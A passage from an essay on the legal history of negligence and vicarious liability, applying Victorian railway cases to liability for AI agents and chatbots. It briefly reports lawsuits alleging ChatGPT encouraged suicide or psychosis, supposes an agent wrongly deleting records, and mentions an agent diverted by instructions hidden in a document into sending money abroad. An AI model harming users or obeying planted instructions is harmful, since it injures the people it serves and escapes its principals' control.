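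That connection is even harder to make when the complaint is that OpenAI did nothing. In April 2026 the families of seven people killed or injured in a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued the company for failing to warn the police about the alleged attacker. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that thirty more complaints followed in September. In a separate suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. "Neglect" in Campbell's Act had the same limit, since failing to act was a wrong only if the law required action.

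Few of these questions have an answer yet. In February 2026 a San Francisco court put twelve cases against OpenAI under one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Lawyers had told the judge in July to expect 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, thought the litigation could last for years. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

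The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge ruled against OpenAI in April 2026, letting a suit by Soelberg's own estate continue alongside the Adams case in the state court. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

In one of the newest cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT, which his family alleges persuaded him that life was suffering. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, filed the suit in October, along with two for people who survived but say the chatbot made them psychotic. Under the rule in *Blake*, the survivors could claim for their own suffering, but Mathias's parents could claim almost nothing, because a schoolboy does not support his parents. The same would be true of the Garcia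 and Raine families. California avoids this result by letting parents claim for the loss of a child's companionship.

A family that wins may still not collect all its damages. Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. The winner of a lawsuit against a bankrupt company usually has to share what is left with the company's other creditors. This is a good reason to sue a richer defendant as well, as Garcia did.

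### The delivery van

Under the 1846 Act, the family of the pedestrian killed by the self-driving van could claim their £600,000 loss for themselves. The Act's list of relatives includes the two children, but it would include the partner only if the couple had married. If half of the yearly £24,000 went to an unmarried partner, the claim would fall to £300,000. Parliament has since let partners claim if they had lived with the dead person for at least two years, and has added a fixed sum for grief that some close relatives can receive.

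The pecuniary rule also affects how much reason the van's owner has to be careful. The £100 sensor was worth £300 to an owner who expected to pay £600,000. If the likely victim is a pensioner who gives a grandchild £2,000 a year and would have continued for ten more years, the loss is £20,000 and the sensor is worth £10. An owner who considered only damages would therefore have less reason to take care near a care home than near an office.

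Those figures hold only if the family is certain to win. If the family has only a one-in-four chance of proving that somebody did wrong, the owner pays an average of £150,000 for a death, and the sensor is worth £75 to the owner, which is less than it costs. Buying it makes financial sense only if the chance is at least one in three.

The family's chances depend on what the pedestrian could have proved had they survived with only a broken leg, for example that the delivery firm neglected the brakes or that the developer released a driving model it knew was unreliable. The Hatfield family could produce a cracked rail that the company had turned over and used again. The van's victims may have only its camera footage and a model that nobody can fully explain, and there is no driver to question.

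## Negligence: what an injured person had to prove

Under the 1846 Act, a family could claim only if the dead person could have sued had they survived. After a railway accident, the family usually had to prove negligence. Negligence claims were fairly new, because until the early nineteenth century English lawyers classified accidents mainly by how the injury had happened.

### From coach collisions to a general rule

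A claimant had to use one of several set forms of action, which Parliament did not abolish until 1875. Trespass covered direct injuries and "case" covered indirect ones. In the lawyers' standard example, a man hit by a log as it was thrown into the road sued in trespass. A man who tripped over the log later sued in case, and had to show that someone had been negligent.

Faster coaches made this distinction awkward. Their speed rose from 4 or 5 miles an hour in 1750 to between 10 and 14 by 1830, and collisions increased. Someone run down by a coach had suffered a direct injury, so trespass seemed the right form of action. But the coachman seldom had enough money to be worth suing, and a claimant could sue the coachman's employer only through an action in case. In *Williams v Holland* (1833) the judges allowed an action in case even after a direct collision, as long as the driver had not caused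 it deliberately. Strangers with no contract between them could now sue over careless driving whether the injury was direct or indirect.

An injured person could still lose if the defendant's duty arose from a contract with someone else. In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842) a mail coach broke down and lamed its driver. The driver lost because Wright had promised only the Postmaster General that he would keep the coach in repair. Manufacturers had much the same protection until *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer that a friend had bought, from a bottle with a snail in it. The House of Lords held that the manufacturer owed a duty of care to whoever drank the beer.

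A claimant today has to prove four things: that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss was of a kind that the law compensates and the defendant could have foreseen. A coachman who races down an empty street is careless, but nobody can sue him for negligence if he does no damage.

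### Carpue's action against the Brighton railway

On 2 October 1841 a Brighton train derailed in a cutting near Haywards Heath, on a stretch of line that had opened in July. Four people died, including two servants of Dr Carpue, a surgeon in his seventies. Another passenger, the banker Lionel de Rothschild, found Carpue lying between the wheels and helped pick him up.

Carpue sued the company for his injuries. His servants had been travelling in the same carriage, but their families could not sue, because Parliament had not yet passed the 1846 Act. Lord Denman and a jury tried Carpue's case in the Queen's Bench in December 1842, and Cuckfield Connections' *1842* (2020) reprints a newspaper report of the evidence.

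The witnesses suggested several causes, but none was certain. It had rained heavily, and a labourer named Copley and ten men had been draining the cutting for days. Copley had signalled to every train to slow down. The company's engineer insisted that the track lay on solid rock. Estimates of the train's speed ranged from 22 to about 30 miles an hour. The driver of the front engine, Charles Goldsmith, was about 22 years old and had been driving for little more than a month. He saw Copley's signal but did not slow down any further.

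The train also had two engines. Sir T. Smith, a former Inspector-General of Railroads, thought this unsafe and would have split the train and sent the halves fifteen minutes apart. But he admitted that railways everywhere used two engines, and sometimes three or four.

The company's lawyer argued that accidents happened even on the best-run railways, and that it was wrong to assume negligence whenever one did. A government officer had approved the line, and the drivers were sober. The jury nevertheless awarded Carpue £250.

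Carpue could win without proving why the engine left the rails. According to the law report, Denman told the jury that the company had sole management of both the engines and the track, so they could presume it had been careless unless it explained the accident. A passenger was in no position to give that explanation.

### When the accident itself is evidence

Carpue's leading lawyer was the Attorney General, Sir Frederick Pollock. Twenty-one years later, as a judge, Pollock gave the best-known statement of the same idea. A barrel of flour had fallen from a window above a flour dealer's shop and hit a passer-by named Byrne. According to Justia's *Byrne v. Boadle*, one witness had seen the barrel fall but did not know how it happened, and the only other witness besides Byrne was a surgeon. The trial judge dismissed the claim.

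The Court of Exchequer reversed that decision in November 1863, and Byrne got £50. Pollock said that in some cases *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Barrels do not normally roll out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, and he thought it absurd to make the injured man find witnesses from the warehouse.

*Scott v The London and St Katherine Docks Co* (1865), in which bags of sugar fell on a customs officer, set out a test for inferring negligence from an accident. The thing that did the damage must have been under the defendant's management, and the accident must be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen when the people in charge take proper care. If both are true and the defendant offers no explanation, the accident is reasonable evidence of negligence.

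Two cases about sparks from railway engines show how much depended on the second condition. An engine could throw sparks even when it was run carefully, so a fire was weaker evidence of negligence than a falling barrel. In *Aldridge v The Great Western Railway Company* (1841), sparks burned a farmer's stack of beans. The parties agreed that the engine was of the usual kind and that the company had used it in the ordinary way, and the court would not infer negligence from the fire alone. In *Piggot v The Eastern Counties Railway Company* (1846), the company had not proved that it took any precaution against sparks, and the court upheld a finding of negligence.

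### The flaw in the wheel

A company could defeat the inference with a good enough explanation. In *Readhead v Midland Railway* (1869), the iron tyre of a carriage wheel broke and the accident injured a passenger. An air bubble in the weld had weakened the tyre, and no inspection known at the time would have revealed the flaw.

The passenger argued that the company had in effect guaranteed that the carriage was sound. The judges decided that a railway owed its passengers only reasonable care, even though the rule for goods was stricter. This was partly because they thought it unjust to treat the contract as including a promise that no company could be sure of keeping.

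One objection to the judges' reason is that a company that could not have found the bubble could still have paid for the injury and spread the cost over its fares. The decision instead left that cost with the passenger who happened to be in the carriage.

### The injured person's own carelessness

Under the defence of contributory negligence, a claimant who proved negligence could still recover nothing if his own carelessness had contributed to the injury. In *Butterfield v Forrester* (1809), a man repairing his house had left a pole across part of the road. Butterfield rode into it at dusk, riding too fast to see it, though a careful rider would have. He recovered nothing, although the man who left the pole was also at fault.

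Judges softened the rule on contributory negligence when the defendant had a later chance to avoid the accident. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), the owner of a donkey had left it on the highway with its forefeet tied together. A wagon going too fast killed it, and the owner won because the driver could have avoided the animal with ordinary care. In 1945 Parliament replaced the complete defence with a partial one, which reduces the damages according to the claimant's share of the blame.

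### Which claimants won

The historian R. W. Kostal, whom Shiels quotes, found that between 1840 and 1875 passengers generally won their injury claims against railway companies and employees generally lost theirs. He attributes this to deliberate choices by the judges. The companies resented passengers' claims, and by the 1850s they were asking Parliament to treat passengers, like workers, as having accepted the physical risks of the railway.

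According to Davidson's (1995) review, *Law and English Railway Capitalism*, Kostal read widely in the railway and legal press, and his book includes figures on passenger claims. Court cases are an incomplete record of what injured people received, because companies settled many claims privately. In the early 1870s the railways killed about 1,300 people a year and injured more than 4,000, and over half of these casualties were employees.

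### Who owes a duty of care over an AI agent?

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) sets out how English courts would probably apply existing law to AI, and concludes that negligence law can cope with it. The statement was written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. It carries weight but does not bind any court. The taskforce's job includes promoting the use of English law, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), so a finding that the law was inadequate would have been surprising.

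The statement treats the parties behind an AI system differently. A careless user or a firm that builds a narrow application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, according to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. A developer of a general-purpose model is usually unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the example of a tool for reading medical scans. The tool's maker may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool made harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model could more easily argue that it never had hospitals in mind.

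That argument is weaker for a developer that sells its model as an agent. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the lawyers who wrote the statement also thought the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. A company that trains and advertises a model for coding can hardly claim it did not expect the model to handle files.

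For deliberate misuse, however, the statement says it is "not impossible" for a developer to be liable for creating a source of danger if it releases a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that the model could do certain kinds of harm. It says such cases are likely to be rare, and compares developers to knife makers, who know that some buyers will stab people. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison, because one misused model can do far more damage than one knife. This is the victims' most plausible negligence claim against the developer whose model the untraceable agent used. They would have to show what safeguard was missing and that it would have survived in a downloaded copy, which the operator was free to alter.

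### What reasonable care means

The taskforce expects reasonable care by a professional using AI to include checking that the tool suits the job, understanding it well enough and reviewing its output. The Law Gazette reports that the statement also raises the possibility that a lawyer could be liable for not using AI for a task when a careful lawyer would have used it.

Reviewing output is harder with an agent, because people use agents to avoid approving every step. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that proposes no reforms, describes "automation complacency", in which operators assume a system is infallible as it improves and stop watching it closely. It might be more realistic to expect users to have the agent work on a copy of the files or ask before doing anything irreversible, and to expect deployers to make those the default settings.

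According to the law firm A&O Shearman, a software firm that has issued updates to deal with risks may be more likely to owe a duty of care, because it has taken some responsibility for safety. That seems to penalise firms for fixing faults, but the lawyers think firms will keep issuing updates because leaving a known fault unrepaired makes an accident more likely and looks worse in court.

When a precaution is well known, a negligence rule can give an owner a strong reason to take it. Take the delivery van's £100 sensor, which halves the chance of a death from 0.001 to 0.0005. An owner without it is careless and expects to pay 0.001 × £600,000, or £600. An owner with it has taken reasonable care and pays nothing, even if the van kills someone. The sensor therefore saves its owner £600 in expected damages. The remaining danger still costs families an average of 0.0005 × £600,000, or £300,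 and nobody compensates them.

This works only if a court knows that the sensor exists and thinks a careful owner would have bought it. Courts usually judge care by common practice, but they aren't bound by it, and the jury found for Carpue even though all the railways ran trains with two engines. Still, a judge who has heard that the whole industry tests its models in a certain way will need a good reason to call that careless. If no known test could reveal a fault, a court would treat it much like the bubble in the Midland Railway's wheel, and AI models have many such faults.

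### Is an unpredicted act foreseeable?

Defendants might argue that nobody could have foreseen what an AI agent did. The Law Commission gives the example of a domestic robot that injures a baby while cleaning. Its makers had designed it to avoid hurting people, and it had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. Nobody knows whether it mistook the baby for rubbish or decided that the house would stay cleaner without a baby in it.

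A court would probably find that the injury was foreseeable. Even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the claimant need only show that the makers could have foreseen that a machine moving around a house might hurt a baby who lives there, not exactly how it would happen. The Law Commission points out that this reasoning may go too far, because with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected", so almost any harm might count as foreseeable.

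A related defence is that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation between the human mistake and the harm. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the taskforce answers this by comparing an autonomous AI to a child. If an adult carelessly leaves a child with something dangerous, the child's decision to play with it usually does not excuse the adult, even if the child acted deliberately. Under the resulting rule, as given in Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, developers and deployers are liable for what a system does autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Foreseeability depends on the system's abilities, its autonomy and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

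That summary makes liability sound more automatic than it is. An adult is liable for harm a child causes only if the adult's own carelessness allowed it. Even if a court found the harm foreseeable, the robot's makers could still win the case, because they had tested the robot thoroughly and may have taken all reasonable care.

### Proving what went wrong inside a model

Carpue did not have to explain the derailment, but a person harmed by an AI agent may have trouble relying on the same inference of negligence. One company ran Carpue's train, employed its drivers and maintained the track, whereas an agent's developer, deployer and user each control part of what it does. Agents can also make mistakes when nobody has been careless, so a mistaken deletion is more like a spark from an engine than a falling barrel. The inference would be stronger against a single company that trains a driving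 model and runs the vans that use it.

Without it, the claimant needs evidence from inside the system. The Law Commission expects this to require expensive experts, who may be unable to get that evidence because the developer treats it as a trade secret. Even full access may not be enough. The paper quotes the AI developer Anthropic as saying of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

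The basic test of causation is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. A court could not run Carpue's train again with one engine, but experts may be able to run an agent again with a different setting. A&O Shearman report that the taskforce suggests such simulations. Suppose that in 1,000 trials with each setting, an agent wrongly deletes records 40 times when it can delete freely and 4 times when it has to ask first. Letting it delete without asking accounts for 36 of the 40 deletions, or 90%. In a civil court, that figure has to exceed 50%. If the agent still wrongly deleted records 25 times when it had to ask, letting it delete freely would account for only 15 of the 40, or about 38%, and the claimant would probably fail.

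The experts would need the same version of the model and a record of the original task. Courts are also wary of inferring what happened in one case from a statistical average. But if a defendant should have kept logs but didn't, a judge can treat the claimant's evidence more generously.

A claimant can sometimes succeed without meeting the but-for test. It may be enough that the defendant materially contributed to the harm. *AI and liability* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) reports that the final statement covers this point more fully than the draft. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers with an asbestos cancer could not prove which employer's asbestos had caused it, and the House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. The courts have not applied that exception outside personal injury, so it would probably not help someone who has lost money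 or data. New EU rules go further by letting courts order disclosure and sometimes presume that a product was defective.

Even a good claim may not be worth bringing. Suppose that each side spends £80,000 on lawyers and experts, and the loser pays for both. A claimant who has lost £400,000 stands to gain £400,000 or lose £160,000, so they need a chance of winning above about 29% to come out ahead on average. A claimant who has lost £40,000 needs a chance above 80%. An AI agent that does a little damage to each of many people could therefore cause large total losses without making it worthwhile for any of them to sue alone.

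### Loss that is only financial

English courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence that costs someone money without injuring a person or damaging property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor carelessly cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory's owner recovered £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the profit lost on that metal, but not the £1,767 it would have made on four more batches while the power was off.

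The judges feared that liability for purely economic loss would have no limit, since a power cut can cost every business in a district money. AI raises the same worry on a larger scale, because one faulty model may serve millions of customers. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* says the taskforce's draft described the negligence analysis as essentially the same for physical and economic loss. The steps may be the same, but a duty of care is much harder to establish for economic loss, because the claimant usually has to show a special relationship with the defendant, such as one in which the defendant took on responsibility for a task and the claimant relied on it.

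Deleted data doesn't fit neatly into either category. In 1991 the Court of Appeal upheld a hacker's conviction for criminal damage because he had altered the magnetic particles on computer disks. In 2014 it decided that a database was not property that anyone could physically possess. Someone claiming for property damage must also normally have owned or possessed the damaged thing, and people often keep their data on somebody else's computers.

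### The deleted records

If the supplier sues the developer or the deployer in negligence for its £400,000 loss, it will probably fail. Both companies followed accepted practice, so the supplier would have to persuade a judge that the practice itself was careless, perhaps because asking before a permanent deletion would have taken almost no time or money. The supplier had no dealings with either company, which makes a special relationship unlikely. It also cannot easily call the loss property damage, because the disks belonged to the customer or to a storage company.

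The supplier would have a stronger claim against the customer, which was holding the supplier's records and may have taken responsibility for looking after them. If the supplier could also prove carelessness, the customer would probably reply that a sensible business keeps a second copy. Under the rule in *Butterfield*, that argument could have defeated the claim. Today a judge who thought the supplier one-quarter to blame would reduce the damages by a quarter, to £300,000.

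Under a contract, the supplier may not have to prove negligence. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between businesses over AI. If the customer had promised to return the records intact, it would have broken that promise however carefully it had worded the agent's task. It could then try to recover the money from the deployer, but software contracts often limit the seller's liability. If the deployer's terms capped that liability at a year's fees of £6,000, the customer would bear £394,000 of the loss.

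In October 2026 the Law Commission provisionally proposed extending product liability law to AI software and to the destruction and corruption of data, which could offer a different route for claims over lost data. The proposal includes a presumption of defect where proof is exceptionally difficult. The consultation described in the Law Commission's *Product liability* runs until 14 January 2027, and a final report should follow late that year. But the present law mainly protects consumers, and the proposal on property covers things used for both private and professional purposes. So a supplier that lost purely commercial records might still have to rely on its contract.

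## Answering for a servant, and the fellow-worker exception

An injured person who can prove carelessness still needs a defendant with money. A signalman earning £1 a week would have needed almost five years' wages to pay the £250 that Carpue's jury awarded. Vicarious liability makes the employer pay, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the employee with great care.

A master answers for a servant's wrong only if the servant committed it in the course of his work. In *Joel v Morrison* (1834), a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian in London, where his work may not have required him to go. Baron Parke told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had made a detour while on his master's business, but not if he was "on a frolic of his own". Courts still make a similar distinction. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket Morrisons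 was not liable for an employee who had published his colleagues' payroll data to take revenge on the company.

### How workers lost the claim

Passengers and strangers could hold a railway company liable for its staff's negligence, but under the rule of common employment, a worker injured by a fellow worker's negligence could not hold their employer liable. Most accounts trace the rule to *Priestley v Fowler* (1837), the first known report of an English employee suing an employer over an injury at work.

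Stein (2003), in *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort of Negligence*, recounts how a Lincolnshire butcher, Thomas Fowler, sent his servant Charles Priestley to market on a wagon of mutton in May 1835. The four horses could not move it. The driver, William Beeton, told Fowler he should be ashamed of sending such a dangerous load, and Fowler called him a damned fool. Other servants pushed the wagon to get it moving. Near Peterborough the men heard a crack and asked an innkeeper to inspect the wagon, which he did by lantern light, finding nothing wrong. Soon afterwards the front axle gave way. About four hundredweight of mutton fell on Priestley, breaking his thigh and dislocating his shoulder, and he spent nineteen weeks at the inn.

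A jury awarded Priestley £100, but the Court of Exchequer overturned the verdict. Its chief judge, Lord Abinger, thought that allowing this claim would extend liability to "an alarming extent". He reasoned that a footman could then sue his master over a drunken coachman, or a servant could sue over a chambermaid who had given him a damp bed. Abinger added that Priestley could have refused to ride, that he probably knew the state of the wagon better than Fowler did, and that a right to damages would make servants less careful.

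Stein argues that lawyers have misread Priestley v Fowler. Priestley blamed Fowler himself for overloading the wagon, and neither side suggested that another servant had been careless. The reports do not make clear who loaded it. In Stein's view, Priestley's lawyer tried and failed to establish that masters owed their servants a duty of care, at a time when negligence was only beginning to cover new relationships. Most Victorian textbook writers read the case the same way.

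Stein is convincing about what the court decided in 1837, but the later reading of the case had some basis. The coachman and chambermaid in Abinger's examples were fellow servants, and other judges soon relied on his reasoning, including Baron Alderson, who gave the judgment in *Hutchinson v York, Newcastle and Berwick Railway* (1850). Stein regards that case as the true source of the English rule.

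Hutchinson was a railway labourer who died when the carriage he was riding in collided with another of the company's carriages. His widow sued under the 1846 Act. Her lawyer asked why a servant should have no remedy when a stranger could sue over the same accident. Alderson answered that a worker accepted the risk of his colleagues' negligence when he took the job. Since Hutchinson could not have sued if he had survived, his widow could not sue either.

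The employer remained liable for its own carelessness, including hiring incompetent staff, but such carelessness was often hard to prove. In *Wigmore v Jay*, decided alongside Hutchinson's case, a bricklayer died when a scaffold with an unsound pole collapsed. A foreman had supervised the work, and the employer was not liable because he had not been there himself. A worker with a good claim also needed someone to pay for the lawsuit. In 1840 the philanthropist Lord Ashley paid for a factory girl to sue after an unfenced shaft caught her dress. The owner conceded £100 in damages, and according to Stein the costs came to £600.

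The House of Lords confirmed the rule in 1858 and applied it to Scotland. In *Bartonshill Coal Company v Jane McGuire, Widow*, Lord Chelmsford said the two workers had to be engaged in "the same common work", because nobody could be expected to foresee risks unconnected with his own job. But courts read "common work" broadly. In *Morgan v The Vale Of Neath Railway Company* (1865), porters moving an engine knocked a carpenter off a scaffold beside the line. His job had little in common with theirs, but the court held that anyone whose work brought him near the trains accepted the risk of careless traffic staff, and that his wages reflected it.

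### A guard and a distant signalman

Suppose a guard is riding at the back of a train that has stopped on the line. A signalman five miles away forgets the stopped train and lets a second one through. The collision cripples the guard and injures a passenger in the next carriage. Under the rule of common employment, the passenger can make the company pay for the signalman's mistake, but the guard can sue only the signalman.

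Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts gave the fullest defence of this result in *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842). An engine-driver had lost the use of a hand when his train ran off the rails at a switch that another employee had allegedly left in the wrong position, and Shaw rejected his claim. English judges took the opinion seriously enough that Lord Cranworth attached all of it to a judgment in the Bartonshill litigation.

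Shaw's main argument was that wages already paid for the risk. Farwell earned two dollars a day, more than he had earned as a machinist, and had taken the job knowing its dangers. Suppose the guard earns £60 a year and has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident like this, which would cost him twenty years' wages, or £1,200. The risk costs him an average of £1 4s. a year (£1,200 ÷ 1,000), so for Shaw's argument to hold, his wages would have to be that much higher than the pay for an equally skilled but safer job.

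Even if guards were paid extra for the risk, the crippled guard would have received £1 4s. a year against a loss of £1,200. The extra pay would have protected him only if he spent it on insurance. It would also have given the company little reason to train its signalmen, unless guards knew which companies were safer and demanded more from the others. Passengers also knew that trains collide, but the courts did not treat their fares as discounted for the risk of careless signalmen.

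Shaw also argued that workers protected one another better than a lawsuit could. Each was "an observer of the conduct of the others" and could report a careless colleague, or leave if the employer did nothing. That makes some sense for two men lifting a rail, but a train guard cannot see the signalman, may not know his name, and learns of his mistake only when the trains collide.

Farwell's lawyer raised this objection. Shaw replied that judges could not draw a workable line based on distance, since men at separate fires in a blacksmith's shop might work independently a few feet apart, while men in a ropewalk might work on the same rope hundreds of feet apart. He added that the rule rested on the contract of employment and did not depend on workers being able to watch each other. But no contract mentioned the subject, and Shaw had inferred the term partly from what would make everyone safer.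 If watching could not protect the guard, there was less reason to assume that he had agreed to the term.

Shaw's hypothetical example shows how arbitrary the result could be. If one company owned the track and another ran the trains, he thought, an engine-driver might be able to sue the track company over its switchman's mistake. So our guard might have a claim if the signalman worked for a different company, although the guard's wages, the danger and his view of the signal box would be the same.

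Abinger's fear of endless claims also fits the guard's case badly. The company already had to pay every passenger the signalman injured, and the guard would add one more claim. Railways injured so many of their workers that such claims could have cost them a great deal in total, but the possible claimants were limited to the people on the payroll.

Historians have proposed other motives for the judges. In *Victorian Tort Liability For Workplace Injuries* (2008), Stein argues that English judges resisted employers' liability mainly because they believed in the political economy of the day, under which workers made their own bargains. Raw (2013), in *Compassion Without Compensation*, puts much of the blame on one judge, Baron Bramwell. Bramwell may have made the rule harsher, but he joined the bench only in 1856, six years after Hutchinson's widow lost her case.

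### From the casualties of the 1870s to abolition in 1948

Between 1872 and 1875 the railways killed or injured at least 2,650 of their own workers a year, more than half of all railway casualties. Many of these accidents were probably the victim's own fault or nobody's, but when a fellow worker was to blame, the company usually owed no compensation.

Trade unions campaigned against the rule, and Parliament passed the Employers' Liability Act in 1880. The Act let railway staff and other manual workers sue over certain kinds of carelessness by a fellow worker, including anyone in charge of a signal, points or an engine on a railway. The guard in the example could now sue the company. But the Act capped damages at three years' wages, so he would get £180, or 15% of his £1,200 loss, and he could still get nothing if he was partly to blame.

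Employers could also avoid the Act. In *Griffiths v Earl of Dudley* (1882), the court held that a miner could sign away his rights under it, and that his agreement bound his widow. And the Act left the old rule in place for most accidents between ordinary workmates, such as two men repairing the track. The Trades Union Congress's *Compensation for injuries* describes the Act as going only part of the way. Railway staff were still unlikely to receive compensation until the Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897, according to Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *I heard the sound of the train*.

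Parliament abolished common employment in 1948, more than a century after Priestley's accident. Courts have since extended vicarious liability beyond employees. In *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016), a prisoner working in a prison kitchen dropped a sack of rice on the catering manager. The Supreme Court made the ministry pay for the prisoner's carelessness, although he had no contract of employment.

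### Can software be a servant?

Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong that another person has committed. The prisoner in *Cox* was a person who owed the catering manager a duty to take care. An AI agent resembles a servant in that it follows instructions, works for somebody else's benefit and selects how to do much of the job, but software is not a legal person. It therefore owes nobody a duty and cannot commit a wrong for its user to answer for.

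Vicarious liability still covers the people who work with the agent. If a firm's technician carelessly gives an agent permission to delete everything, the firm has to pay for the technician's mistake. It leaves a gap when everyone involved took reasonable care but the agent did something that would have been careless for a person to do.

This gap gives firms a reason to replace employees with AI agents even when the agents are no safer. If a human clerk carelessly pays a customer's money into the wrong account, the employer is liable. If an AI agent makes the same mistake and no person was careless, the employer may escape a negligence claim, although the customer loses the same amount.

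Lawyers have suggested two ways to close the gap, which would work best together. One is to treat whatever an agent does in the course of its task as the act of the person or firm it works for. Shaw explained ordinary vicarious liability in much the same way in *Farwell*, writing that a servant's act on the job was "so far the act of the master". But treating the agent's act as the firm's would not be enough for a negligence claim, because a court would still need to decide whether the act was careless.

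Under the other proposal, the test is whether a careful person doing the same job would have acted as the agent did. Neither proposal would require the electronic personhood that the European Parliament once considered. A court would not have to ask what the agent knew or intended, and the victim would not have to explain how the model worked, which could make a claim much easier to prove. For example, the family of the pedestrian killed by the delivery van could use the van's camera footage to show that a careful driver would have braked.

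A human standard can be too low, however. Suppose the pedestrian stepped out so late that no human driver could have stopped. The van's computer reacts faster and would have stopped if it had not misclassified the pedestrian as a shadow. The owner would not be liable under the human standard, although the machine failed at something it should do well.

A weaker objection is that the standard is too harsh on an agent that makes fewer but stranger mistakes than people do. If human clerks carelessly misdirect 40 payments in every 100,000 and an agent misdirects 4 that a careful clerk would have avoided, the firm using the agent would have to pay for all 4. But it would have to pay for 40 if it used human clerks, so it would still save money by switching.

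Another objection is that employers can interview, train, question and dismiss their staff, while an agent's user has much less influence over how it behaves. A business can still choose which agent to buy, what it may touch and when it must stop for approval, so it has some means of preventing harm. It is harder to justify employer-like liability for a private person who asks an agent to book a holiday, so the rule could apply only to agents used in business.

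Courts would also need a version of the "frolic" test. An agent that deletes the wrong files while tidying them is still doing its job, though badly. If an agent sends money abroad because a stranger hid instructions in a document, it is arguably no longer working for its user. The victim might then have to show that the user or deployer carelessly left the agent open to that kind of attack.

### Moffatt v Air Canada and California's AB 316

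Courts may be able to avoid the question by treating the AI system as part of the company. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot indicated that a passenger could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a refund.

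In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and said that the chatbot was simply part of the company's website. The argument would have been weak even if Moffatt had been chatting with a human employee, since employers answer for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work.

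The tribunal found Air Canada itself negligent, rather than vicariously liable, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. But the decision contains nothing about how the airline had tested the chatbot or how often the chatbot was wrong. The tribunal inferred carelessness largely from a contradiction between two parts of the airline's website, which came close to holding the airline liable simply because the answer was wrong.

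A few days after *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* was decided, the law professor Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases. Some later claimants have also blamed the company directly. The Raine family's suit against OpenAI, for example, does not depend on treating ChatGPT as an employee.

The reasoning in *Moffatt* works well for a chatbot that gives information, because a company speaks through its website. It is less clear whether all of an AI agent's actions on other people's systems are acts of the company in the same sense.

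California now bars Air Canada's kind of argument by statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted. Claimants must still prove that the defendant did something wrong. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else, and the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to make this clearer, according to a California Legislature analysis (2025).

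These exceptions still allow much of the banned argument. A developer may not tell a California court that its agent deleted the records on its own, but it may argue, perhaps with the same evidence, that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. AB 316 therefore mainly stops companies from presenting the agent as a separate wrongdoer. It does not make them liable for the agent as they would be for an employee, or determine which of the companies behind an agent should pay.

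### Who is the master?

If courts did treat an agent as a servant, they would have to decide whose servant it was. Judges faced a similar problem with hired coachmen. In *Quarman v Burnett* (1840), two ladies owned a carriage but regularly hired horses and a driver from a stable owner. The driver left the horses unattended, and they bolted and caused an accident. The ladies had told him where to go and provided his livery, but the court held that they were not liable because he was the stable owner's servant.

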